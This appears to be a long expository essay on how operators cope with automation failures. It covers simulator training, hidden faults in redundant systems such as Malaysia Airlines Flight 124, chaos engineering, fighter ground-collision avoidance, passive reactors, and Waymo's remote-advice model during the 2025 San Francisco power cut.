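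Ten of the pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated one kind of run several times before moving to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and heard the explanation after their first attempt. For them, the researchers also mixed up the order of the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which the engine failed. This second group took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two courses by progress in the simulator could easily have preferred the predictable one.

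The main test combined familiar failures in a new way. The right engine lost much of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effectiveness. With one engine pulling harder than the other, the aircraft tends to roll and turn, and below about 80 knots the control surfaces can no longer counteract this. The pilots had practised handling uneven thrust, but nobody had shown them how to land in this condition. They had to work out that they should either keep their speed up or use little power and descend more steeply.

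Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in flight. Three pilots in that group responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made the imbalance worse. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots near the end of the flight, pilots with predictable practice averaged 56% power on the good engine, while pilots with varied practice averaged 19%. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the faults, but the varied group seems to have understood better what to do about them.

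The researchers also tested whether varied practice helped with a fault unrelated to the practice runs, the falling airspeed reading described above. Pilots with varied practice identified it in 118 seconds on average and the others in 136 seconds, but this difference could easily be due to chance with nine pilots counted in each group. The two groups found the event about equally surprising.

Varied practice helped a great deal when a new situation depended on principles the pilots had practised, and had no clear effect when it did not. The sample is too small to rule out a modest general benefit. Still, half an hour of varied practice with engines and rudders probably teaches people about those systems rather than a general skill of handling the unexpected. A trainer who wants crews to cope with unlisted failures therefore has to build practice around principles that many such failures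 will involve.

### Practising with a machine that is wrong

When automated systems fail, they often give the operator a wrong answer. Trainers can warn operators that this happens or let them experience it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the two approaches with 24 people who controlled a simulated process plant. A computer aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check its diagnoses against the plant's readings. Some participants only heard that the aid might be wrong, while others also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

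Participants who had experienced errors checked more of the relevant readings afterwards, but not all the ones they needed. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they tended to be those who had checked least. Exposure to errors therefore reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

Training operators with a diagnostic aid that is sometimes wrong is a promising way to prepare them for unlisted failures, because it teaches them to compare the aid's diagnosis with the raw readings. Operators who do this can catch a wrong diagnosis whatever caused it. The check works only if the readings are independent of the aid, and it takes time even when the aid is right. If the aid errs in one training case out of ten but only one real case in 10,000, operators may also trust it too little at first and then, after months without an error, stop checking altogether.

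Airport security tries to prevent that decline by continuing the exposure on the job. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons that almost never appear, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people stay accurate when targets became rare again.

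Because real weapons are rare, screening software adds false images of weapons to the scans of some real bags. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the image was false, and it records the images the screener missed. Suppose one bag in a million contains a weapon and a screener checks 100,000 bags a year. The screener would see a real weapon about once a decade. If the software adds a false image to one bag in 100, the screener gets 1,000 chances a year to practice finding a weapon and learn whether they were right.

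In that illustration there are 10,000 false weapons for every real one, so a screener could reasonably assume that any weapon on the screen is a test. The software guards against this by revealing whether the weapon is a test only after the screener has reported it. That works because reporting a bag causes little disruption. A reactor operator who suspected a test might hesitate before shutting down the plant in a real emergency, while an operator who took a test for a real failure might shut it down unnecessarily. Something similar happened at Atlanta's airport in 2006, when officials halted screening after a screener saw what looked like a bomb. The software had failed to identify it as a test image.

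The false images also come from a library, so screeners practise finding the kinds of weapon somebody has thought to include. This practice helps them stay alert for rare threats but may not help them recognise new ones.

### How airlines choose what to practise

Traditional airline training starts from a list of manoeuvres that a pilot must perform to a set standard, whereas competency-based training starts from abilities that pilots need in many situations, such as communication, workload management and problem-solving. Instructors look for specific behaviours, such as whether a pilot recovers well from an interruption. The idea is that a pilot who is good at managing workload will manage it in an emergency that is not on any list.

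Evidence-based training applies this idea to airline pilots' refresher sessions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, published a manual for it in 2013. Airlines use data from accidents, incidents and routine flights to decide which problems matter most for each generation of aircraft. In the simulator, instructors first assess how a crew handles a realistic flight, then have the crew practise basic manoeuvres, and spend the remaining time on scenarios that exercise its weaker abilities.

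Evidence from past flights is a better basis for training than a list that reflects the accidents of an earlier generation of aircraft. But this evidence is mainly about what has gone wrong. It does not come from trials showing that crews trained this way handle new failures better, and it cannot include a failure that has not happened yet. Instructors also have to agree on what good problem-solving looks like, which is harder than agreeing on whether a pilot stayed within 100 feet of an altitude.

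Trainers can use a classification of failures to find gaps in their scenarios, as Skraaning and Jamieson suggested for their taxonomy. Van Paassen and colleagues propose a second classification, which compares what automation does with the skill and rule levels of human behaviour. They intend it mainly for designers, but a trainer could also use it to check a programme. Three of its four classes closely match Skraaning and Jamieson's kinds of automation failure. Van Paassen and colleagues add a separate class for design failures, in which the automation does what its designers programmed but in a situation they did not foresee.

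Van Paassen and colleagues give a recent example of a design failure. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the loss of cabin pressure made the cockpit door open automatically, and it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. For a systemic failure, they return to the two MAX crashes. The faulty angle-of-attack reading that set off MCAS also lowered the captain's altitude and speed readings, shook the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered a message about differing control forces. A trainer who reproduced only the MCAS movements would give crews a much easier problem than the real one.

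Trainers can use such a classification to check whether every scenario in a programme involves a broken part. If so, the crews have never practised with automation that is working as designed and is still wrong. Trainers cannot use it to predict which design failure will happen next.

### Mohrmann's proposal to redefine airmanship

A more ambitious proposal would change what pilots think their job is. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, argues that airlines have become very safe by having crews and machines do the same things in the same way every time. Accidents per million flights fell by 60% between 2001 and 2019. But according to Mohrmann, this uniformity has also made the system "brittle", which means it performs very well in situations somebody has planned for and fails badly outside them. Pilots adapt less well than designers assume because they seldom have to, and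 more complex aircraft will require them to adapt more.

Under Mohrmann's "Airmanship 2.0", crews facing a problem first assume that they do not fully understand it, and switch to the standard procedure once they find that the situation is familiar. Mohrmann argues that crews now tend to assume a situation is simpler than it is. He keeps the discipline, skill and knowledge of traditional airmanship, and adds that pilots should accept that the aircraft may behave in ways they cannot predict, learn to recover their concentration after a shock, and treat their understanding of the aircraft as a model that may be wrong.

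Procedures remain useful in this scheme, partly because they can help a crew learn about the fault. If the crew completes a checklist and the aircraft does not respond as expected, they have reason to doubt their diagnosis. Mohrmann wants pilots to use both approaches routinely, because someone who follows procedures all year will find it hard to start questioning them in an emergency.

The crash of a West Air Sweden jet strongly supports the proposal. During a night flight, a failed sensor unit made the captain's display show the nose rising steeply, and the autopilot disconnected. The display briefly warned that the two pilots' instruments disagreed. But when the false angle passed a limit, the software removed items classed as less important from the screen, including that warning, and added a prompt to push the nose down. The captain pushed at once, and the aircraft hit the ground less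 than two minutes later. All these functions were safety features. If the pilots had spent a few seconds comparing their displays, they might have saved the flight.

Another of Mohrmann's cases, AirAsia Flight 8501, is more awkward for the proposal. A fault message about the rudder kept returning after the crew had followed the prescribed steps. After the fourth message, the captain reset two flight-control computers with a circuit breaker, possibly because he had learned of a similar reset during maintenance on the ground. The reset, which Airbus did not list as a permitted action in flight, left the crew flying by hand without the usual protections, and the aircraft rolled, stalled and crashed. Mohrmann regards the reset as adaptation without enough thought about the risks, and argues that a crew trained to investigate from the first message might have decided to tolerate the fault.

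That may be right, but it is much easier to tell good adaptation from bad after the flight. Mohrmann acknowledges that people tend to judge the same kind of departure from procedure by its outcome, which leaves pilots unsure what their employer will support. An airline that encourages crews to adapt should expect some to adapt badly.

Treating every problem as unfamiliar takes time. Suppose 95 of every 100 abnormal events match an existing procedure. A crew that investigates first will delay the right response in those 95 cases to avoid the wrong one in the other five. Investigating first makes sense in cruise, if the aircraft is stable and the delay is harmless, but not when an engine fails on take-off. A rule to investigate first would be safer if it applied only after the crew had stabilised the aircraft, or when no immediate action was necessary.

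Mohrmann argues from accidents, so we cannot tell whether crews trained this way would have done better. Trainers could find out with an experiment like the Delft researchers', as long as it also included ordinary emergencies in which stopping to investigate is a mistake.

### What trainers can and cannot simulate

Instructors can only simulate failures that someone has imagined, and they generally know no more about an aircraft's hidden weaknesses than its engineers do. Before Aloha 243, an instructor would have had no reason to simulate the loss of the cabin roof. But the instructor could have had pilots practise handling any damaged aircraft by testing how it responded before trying to land it, as the crew of Qantas 32 did. Failures have far fewer consequences than causes, so trainers can rehearse the common consequences, such as weak controls and missing or contradictory readings, without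 predicting which fault will produce them.

Simulators are also limited because they reproduce the designers' understanding of the system. If the designers are wrong about how the aircraft behaves, the simulator will teach crews the same mistake. When a simulator runs the aircraft's real software, instructors can reduce this problem by switching off one sensor and seeing what the software does, instead of scripting the symptoms they expect. This might have revealed the disappearing warning on the West Air Sweden jet even if nobody had thought of it, but it would not have revealed the cracks in Aloha 243, because the engineers' equations did not include them.

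The benefits of training may also fade, and the Delft experiment cannot show how fast, because the pilots took the test shortly after practising. When training is repeated, crews who expect a surprise in every session are no longer very surprised, and colleagues who have already flown a scenario may describe it to them. Trainers therefore need a large supply of scenarios and have to keep replacing them.

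Simulator time is expensive. If an airline with 2,000 pilots gave each pair two extra hours a year, it would need 2,000 simulator hours and 4,000 hours of pilots' time. At $500 an hour, the simulator alone would cost $1 million. Halldale's *Training Pilots to Think Beyond the Checklist* reports a cheaper suggestion from Maneerat Tianchai, an aviation lecturer at the University of Southern Queensland, who thinks instructors can build resilience into existing sessions. Tianchai found that experienced airline pilots were more flexible thinkers than aviation students, and concluded that training can develop this ability. The comparison only weakly supports this conclusion, because experienced pilots have also passed years of selection.

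The Delft result is better support because both groups spent about the same time flying. An airline can therefore vary the timing, order and form of the emergencies it already rehearses without buying many more simulator hours. It would still need enough standard practice for failures such as an engine fire, which crews are much more likely to face than a fault nobody has imagined.

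## Building simpler systems that let small faults show

Training can prepare operators only for faults they notice, and a robust system hides many faults. When one part fails, another takes over and the operator sees no change. Some safety researchers conclude that better practice, displays and procedures cannot fix the problems with the operator's job while faults stay hidden. They would change the machine so that people find out about small faults before several combine.

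### The fallacy of defence in depth

Designers of dangerous systems usually provide several protections, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Jens Rasmussen described a weakness in this approach, which he called the "fallacy of defence in depth". The system often shows no response to a single fault because the other protections still work. A technician who leaves a backup valve closed sees the plant run normally and has no reason to go back. People work very reliably when their slips have immediate effects that they can correct, but several layers of protection remove that feedback, so hidden faults accumulate and operators learn nothing from them.

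The length of time a fault stays hidden makes a large difference. Suppose a system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails on average once in 10,000 hours, independently of the other. Nobody can tell that one has failed until the next inspection, when technicians repair whatever they find. If inspections are T hours apart, and T is much less than 10,000, the chance that both channels fail between two inspections is about:

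(T / 10,000)²

With an inspection every 10 hours, the chance that both channels fail between inspections is one in a million, so a double failure happens about once in 10 million hours. Inspecting every 100 hours raises the rate to about once in a million hours, and inspecting every 1,000 hours raises it to about once in 100,000. If nobody ever inspects the channels, the pair lasts 15,000 hours on average, only 50% longer than a single channel.

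Organisations can hide faults in the same way. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) analyses the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, the ship carried too many passengers and too much freight, and managers had moved it to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each department was trying to run its own part of the business efficiently, but the safety of its decisions depended on others made elsewhere in the company that it could not see. Rasmussen argues that competition and the wish to save effort push work steadily towards the limit of what is safe. If weakening one protection has no visible effect, people have little sign of how close they are to that limit.

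### Malaysia Airlines 124

On 1 August 2005 Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur. About 18 minutes after take-off, at roughly 36,500 feet, a low-airspeed message appeared. The speed display then showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose rose to about 18 degrees and the aircraft climbed to around 41,000 feet, at up to 10,560 feet per minute. Its airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning went off.

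The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the upset to a part that had failed four years earlier. A unit on the 777 measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers and can keep working if one fails. Accelerometer number five failed in June 2001 and gave a high reading, whereas most accelerometers read zero when they fail. The unit stopped using it and recorded a maintenance message, but showed the crew nothing. The airline did not have to replace the unit until a further failure produced a message in the cockpit, and would then have had three days to do so. Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided whether to remove a unit earlier "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

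Two more parts of the unit then failed, a processor in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005. Neither failure would have produced a new message, because the existing one already covered any internal fault of this kind.

The unit's software also contained an error. After a restart, it did not check the record showing that number five was faulty. This had no effect until number six failed during Flight 124. The software correctly excluded number six but let number five back in at the same moment. The autopilot and main flight-control computer then received large false acceleration readings, with no indication that they were invalid.

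Every version of the software had contained this error, but in one version other functions suppressed its effect. A revision in December 1998 changed those functions to make the unit easier to repair, and no one noticed that the error could now take effect. The manufacturers' tests had never combined an accelerometer stuck at a high reading, a restart and a second failure. Two accelerometers had failed in units of the same type on four other occasions, but none of those units had given false readings.

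The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The automatic throttle added power, so he pulled the levers back by hand. The crew tried the autopilot again several times, and each time the aircraft left its path. Flying by hand worked, and air traffic controllers confirmed the aircraft's ground speed and altitude. The crew thought they had disconnected the automatic throttle, but they had left its arming switches on, so it added power again during the approach. They landed safely after 46 minutes in the air.

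Boeing gave crews of its other aircraft a checklist for unreliable airspeed but gave 777 crews none, because it had designed the unit to prevent such malfunctions. The redundancy that hid the first fault therefore also left the crew without a procedure. The pitch and roll displays and the standby instruments were correct throughout, but the crew could not be sure which indications to believe.

However, another redundant check made the upset less severe. The flight-control computer compared the accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and limited the extreme values. Boeing had kept this comparison even though analysis and tests during development had indicated that the main unit could not produce such values. A designer set on simplicity might have removed it. The case therefore supports repairing hidden faults more strongly than it supports removing protections.

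### Parameswaran's argument for visible faults

In a 2011 essay, Ashwin Parameswaran, who writes about finance and resilience, used Flight 124 and Air France 447 to describe a cycle he also saw in banking. Automation and redundancy remove small failures, so operators lose the feedback they need to build expertise. When a large failure occurs, they handle it badly. People blame human error, and engineers add more automation and safeguards, which hide more small failures.

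Parameswaran compares this with how traders price options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The standard Black-Scholes-Merton formula assumes prices move smoothly and their volatility, the size of their typical swings, is known and constant. Traders know both assumptions are false. They take the option's market price as given, work backwards to the volatility that would produce it, and use the result to price other contracts. More accurate models exist, but traders have often preferred crude ones because they understand where a crude model goes wrong and can correct for it. Parameswaran cites the mathematician Paul Wilmott, who thought the faults in many supposed improvements on the formula were merely harder to see.

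A crude model needs an expert user. As banks sold more complicated products and gave pricing tools to novices and sales staff, they turned to models that worked without the user's judgement. An experienced trader could then add little to the model's output, and was no better prepared than a novice when the model failed.

The essay ends with this diagnosis, but in the discussion below it, a reader concluded that if engineers cannot automate a system completely, they should perhaps automate less of it than they could, so that operators routinely solve minor problems. Parameswaran agreed and added, as a rule of thumb, that redundancy should not protect a system against non-critical errors, because otherwise people have only catastrophes to learn from. Another reader objected that hard disks constantly correct errors and nobody could usefully look at them all. Parameswaran accepted that there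 was no correct answer.

His argument rests on cases and an imperfect analogy. A trader uses the model all day and can compare its results with market prices, but a pilot may never see a sensor unit go wrong. The rule of thumb also requires designers to know which errors are non-critical, and an error can seem non-critical when it isn't, as a single failed accelerometer did in 2001.

Parameswaran also recognised that the cycle is hard to reverse. If a bank or an airline returned to simpler tools today, people who had never learned to use them would perform worse at first, even if experts could eventually do better. An organisation would have to accept this drop in performance before it saw any benefit.

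### Reporting and repairing absorbed faults

The least disruptive reform is to keep the redundancy but set a deadline for repairing each fault it absorbs. The Flight 124 aircraft had recorded the failure of accelerometer number five, but the accelerometer stayed in the unit for about 1,500 days after it failed. A ten-day deadline would have cut the time in which a second failure could combine with the first by a factor of about 150.

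Repair deadlines cost money because redundant systems have more parts that can fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accelerometer fails once in 100,000 hours and an airline has 100 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year. The airline would have four failures a year with one accelerometer per aircraft, and 24 with six. If each aircraft had 100 units like this, the airline would have 2,400 faults a year to repair, or between six and seven a day. The 777's unit was built this way partly so that airlines could defer such repairs, which lowers maintenance costs and disrupts fewer flights.

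Reports of these faults should normally go to maintenance staff, who can act on them. Announcing every fault in the cockpit would add to the alarms that crews already have reason to dismiss. Reporting to maintenance stops faults from accumulating, but it does not teach the operators anything.

A short briefing before the operator starts work is a reasonable compromise. After Flight 124, Malaysia Airlines told its 777 crews to check the unit for failed accelerometers before departure. If they found one, they had to make sure the backup unit was working and keep the autopilot off below 500 feet. Crews then knew which protection was missing while they still had time to plan for it.

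The manufacturers corrected the software and tested the new version by making several parts fail and then restarting the unit. Boeing added the missing checklist, and the airline added the situation to its simulator training. But none of the changes the ATSB lists required airlines to replace a unit after its first internal fault.

Reports also have to lead to repairs in time. Air France captains reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed caused by icing in less than a year before Flight 447, and the first improved probes reached the airline six days before the crash.

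### Simpler and separable components

Some faults stay hidden because parts interact in ways that nobody can follow. A simpler design has fewer interactions, and a separable one lets operators switch off or replace a part without disturbing the rest. Engineers had separated the parts of the 777's unit physically and electrically, but the same software chose which accelerometers to use, so an error in that software affected all of them. The backup unit had its own accelerometers and gyroscopes, which gave the flight-control computer independent data for comparison.

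Separating functions also helps operators if they can turn a faulty one off completely. The crew of Flight 124 could disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. They did not manage to turn the automatic throttle off completely, because pressing its disconnect switch left it armed and able to start again. Boeing later improved the manual's description of the difference between disconnecting the automatic throttle and disarming it. A design with one obvious way to turn it off and keep it off would have needed less explanation.

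Simpler systems sacrifice some performance. An aircraft that had to be grounded whenever an accelerometer failed would be easier to understand, but it would fly less often. Two separate units weigh and cost more than one. Automatic control can fly an aircraft more efficiently than a person can, and a crude pricing model will sometimes give a bank the wrong price. These losses occur every day, while simplicity helps only when a rare failure occurs, so a company under competitive pressure will tend to choose the more complex design.

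### Deliberate faults in live services

Some software companies cause small failures on purpose. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. The online service should keep running without those servers. If it does not, the engineers who operate it have found a weakness while they are available to respond.

A careful test starts with a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that start each minute. The engineers predict that this measure will stay the same if a particular component fails, then disable that component for a small share of users. They compare these users with a similar group whose service they left alone, and stop the test if the difference becomes too large. The test involves real faults, alarms and repairs, but the engineers limit how far the damage can spread.

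Google has used deliberate outages to correct the overconfidence that reliability produces. Chubby, an internal service that helps many of Google's programs coordinate, failed so seldom that other teams built programs that could not work without it. Google's engineers set a target for how much of the time Chubby should be available. If its availability has been much higher than the target in a quarter, they shut it down for a while. Teams that have come to depend on it too heavily then find out while the change that caused the problem is still recent.

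There is little measured evidence that such tests prevent large outages. In September 2015 a failure in an Amazon database service disrupted many websites. Netflix reported only a brief disruption, and credited exercises in which its engineers had practised moving users out of a whole region of data centres. This is the company's own account of one event, and it doesn't compare Netflix with a similar company that had not practised.

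Deliberate faults can also harm the service's current users. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a minute, and a weekly test affects 1% of them for ten minutes. If half of the affected requests fail, each test causes 500 failures, or 26,000 a year. An hour-long outage of the whole service would cause 600,000. By this count, the tests are worthwhile if they prevent one such outage about every 23 years. This reasoning is plausible for a video service, where a failed request usually means someone has to try again. It would be hard to defend if some of the failures injured people, particularly since those people would not have agreed to take part.

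Most operators of physical systems therefore cannot copy the method in full. An airline cannot block the airspeed probes on a passenger flight to see how the crew reacts, so it has to use a simulator. Nuclear plants do regularly start their backup generators to check that they work, which shortens the time a failed one can go unnoticed. Even these tests carry some risk, because they can put the plant into an unusual state. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply.

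### When more rules weaken a safe system

After an accident, regulators and employers usually add a rule or a safeguard. In *The Demand for Safety and Its Paradoxes*, the French physician and safety researcher René Amalberti (2013) accepts that this makes sense in systems that are not yet very safe, but argues that it can do harm in a system that already has very few accidents. The accidents that remain are exceptional, and the system largely causes them because it has become too rigid and too dependent on procedures to adapt.

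Safety researchers describe the "paradox of almost totally safe systems". Rules and automatic protections keep operators well inside the safe range, so they seldom experience approaching its edge. They become worse at recognising the signs that they are near it and at judging their own abilities. This decline stays hidden until something unusual happens.

Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, use Air France 447 to develop this idea. They distinguish outside limits, such as rules, automatic protections and the laws of physics, from the limits of a crew's own skill and knowledge. The outside limits normally keep the crew out of situations it could not handle, but over time they also reduce the range of situations it can handle. When the automation disconnects, the crew loses that protection and must rely on abilities that the protection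 has allowed to weaken.

Oliver and colleagues therefore warn that stricter limits after a failure will probably make operators even less able to handle disturbances, unless employers act to prevent this. They note that most kinds of aviation accident have become rarer, but loss-of-control accidents have not. These accounted for 43% of deaths in commercial aviation from 2010 to 2014. The figure is consistent with the paradox but does not prove it, because loss of control may be harder to prevent than other kinds of accident and so make up a larger share of those that remain. Oliver and colleagues also analysed only one crash in detail, and they expect the effect to be weaker in less dangerous work.

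Amalberti's warning applies better to some rules than to others. The corrected software on the 777 removed a fault without taking work away from the crew, and the new checklist gave them help they had lacked. A rule requiring pilots to keep the autopilot on whenever possible would prevent some handling errors, but would also give them less practice at flying by hand. An employer can count the prevented errors within a year, but will have more trouble noticing the lost skill.

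## Removing the operator from emergency intervention

Practice, better displays and simpler machines all keep the operator as the last defence, which some engineers think is a mistake. They argue that if people cannot watch a quiet system for hours and then take over within seconds, designers should stop building systems that need them to. The machine should reach a safe state on its own, and people should do work that can wait, such as advising the machine, authorising unusual actions and recovering the system afterwards.

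The argument for removing the operator is strong. Bainbridge argued that monitoring for rare failures is an impossible task, and this proposal would eliminate the task instead of making it slightly easier. Operators would no longer have to maintain emergency skills. Engineers can also test an automatic response thousands of times before relying on it, which they cannot do with a crew. Even after the experienced pilots in the 747 study had diagnosed the blocked airspeed sensors, most of them slowed the aircraft until they got a stall warning.

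Some emergencies also happen too fast for any supervisor to intervene. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to look up and understand the road. It would reach a hazard 100 metres ahead before that driver could respond, regardless of training.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how Airbus and Boeing keep aircraft within it. Airbus uses hard limits, meaning the computers block any pilot command that would damage the structure or cause a loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn the pilot but let the pilot override them.

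A hard limit makes some emergencies much simpler. A pilot who suddenly sees high ground ahead can pull the stick fully back and hold it there, and the computers will keep the wing just short of a stall. With a soft limit, a frightened pilot has to find that point by skill. But a soft limit also lets the pilot do things the designers may not have considered, such as overstressing the wings to avoid hitting the ground.

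The two philosophies overlap more than this contrast suggests. Airbus also tells its designers not to let automation work against the pilot inside the normal envelope unless safety absolutely requires it, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration summary that Kahn and colleagues reproduce. Both manufacturers hold the crew responsible for the flight, and both have good safety records. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is inherently better, provided the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

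Hard limits remove the operator from one kind of emergency, and only while the sensors work. When the probes iced up on Air France 447, the stall protection switched off, and the aircraft's safety depended on the pilots intervening quickly.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. A tight turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out, and a conscious pilot may be disoriented or absorbed in a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

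The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the totals at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The totals probably differ because the organisations counted at different times. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) expects it to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually. It was still in service on F-16s in May 2026, when Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed crews maintaining it.

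Calling an incident a "save" is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. That judgement is most convincing when the pilot was unconscious, because a pilot who was only distracted might have pulled up in time. Popular Science describes two incidents with unconscious pilots, both in F-16s over Nevada and about six months apart.

According to the laboratory, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of those accidents. If both figures hold, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths:

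0.75 × 0.98 ≈ 0.74

The laboratory helped develop the system, so it has an interest in the estimate. The record is still the best evidence that a machine can take over an emergency completely. But this emergency is unusually well suited to automation. The ground does not move, and pulling up is almost always right. The system also waits until the pilot has almost no time left to act, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who has a better plan. Few other emergencies have one correct response that a designer can specify years in advance.

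### Reactors that cool without operators

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive material continues to decay. At Three Mile Island, removing that heat depended on pumped water, and the operators cut the flow. A passive design relies on gravity and convection instead. Water heated by the core becomes less dense and rises. It then loses heat through a metal wall to a large pool, becomes denser and sinks back to the core. This circulation needs no pump, electricity or command.

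The pool limits how long people can stay away. Suppose a small reactor produces a steady 2.5 megawatts of heat after shutdown, and boiling away a kilogram of water absorbs 2.26 megajoules. Over 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds, the pool loses about 287 tonnes:

(2.5 / 2.26) × 259,200 ≈ 287,000 kg

A cube of water less than seven metres on each side would be enough, and a real pool would last longer because the heat declines. Refilling it within three days is slow work that people can do well.

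US staffing rules now reflect this difference. *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (Nuclear News, March 2026) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had finished its new rules for licensing advanced reactors. Companies can choose whether to use the rules, which took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*).

Part 53 creates a class called "self-reliant-mitigation facilities" for plants that meet the NRC's safety criteria without relying on human action to control any event in their safety analysis, according to eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. These plants can employ "generally licensed" operators instead of the individually licensed operators the NRC has traditionally required, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a second-hand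 summary, adds that the rules also allow smaller crews and remote operation. Under the older licensing rules, a company that wants an alternative staffing plan needs an exemption, according to Mondaq.

The NRC's rules sensibly require a company to show that its plant needs no rescue before the requirements for operators are relaxed. The rules are too new to have an operating record. Their main weakness is that a safety analysis covers only the accidents that analysts thought of. A plant could still need help in an accident they missed, and its operators might then be less qualified to give it. The long delay before anyone must act makes this risk easier to accept in a reactor than it would be in an aircraft.

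### Driverless cars that ask for advice

A driverless car's fallback is to stop, ideally at the side of the road. If it is unclear how to proceed, the car's software can request help from a remote employee, who supplies information or suggests a path. The software can accept or reject the advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff cannot steer or brake. If nobody answers a request, the truck must still be able to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

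Waymo runs a large robotaxi service on the same principle. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 cars with about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. The agents do not watch the cars. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. They usually answer within seconds, and the software resolves most requests itself before an agent replies. Waymo also had a tool that let an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training.

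This arrangement avoids the vigilance problem because agents answer questions all day instead of watching a screen where little happens. It also gives people the tasks that don't need an instant response. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The agent had no part in the braking, which had to happen at once.

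Waymo told Markey that in 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, but the difference is large and supports the claim that a car can handle most sudden hazards without human intervention.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that none would disclose how often its staff intervene. It also found that Tesla is an exception to the advice-only rule because it lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

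### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

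City officials give a harsher account. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The mayor said he called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

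Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars were following a cautious rule from Waymo's early days, when the fleet was smaller. Each request was reasonable, but the company had not prepared for so many at once.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 70 agents each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour at unrelated times, 50 arrive every minute and about 25 agents are busy. Chance alone would almost never occupy all 70. Now 1,000 of the cars enter a blackout, and each needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The agents face 233 requests a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests,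 so the queue stops growing when the wait in minutes, w, satisfies:

1,000 / (5 + w) + 2,000 / (60 + w) = 140

The wait is then about four minutes, and nearly half the cars in the blackout are standing still at any moment.

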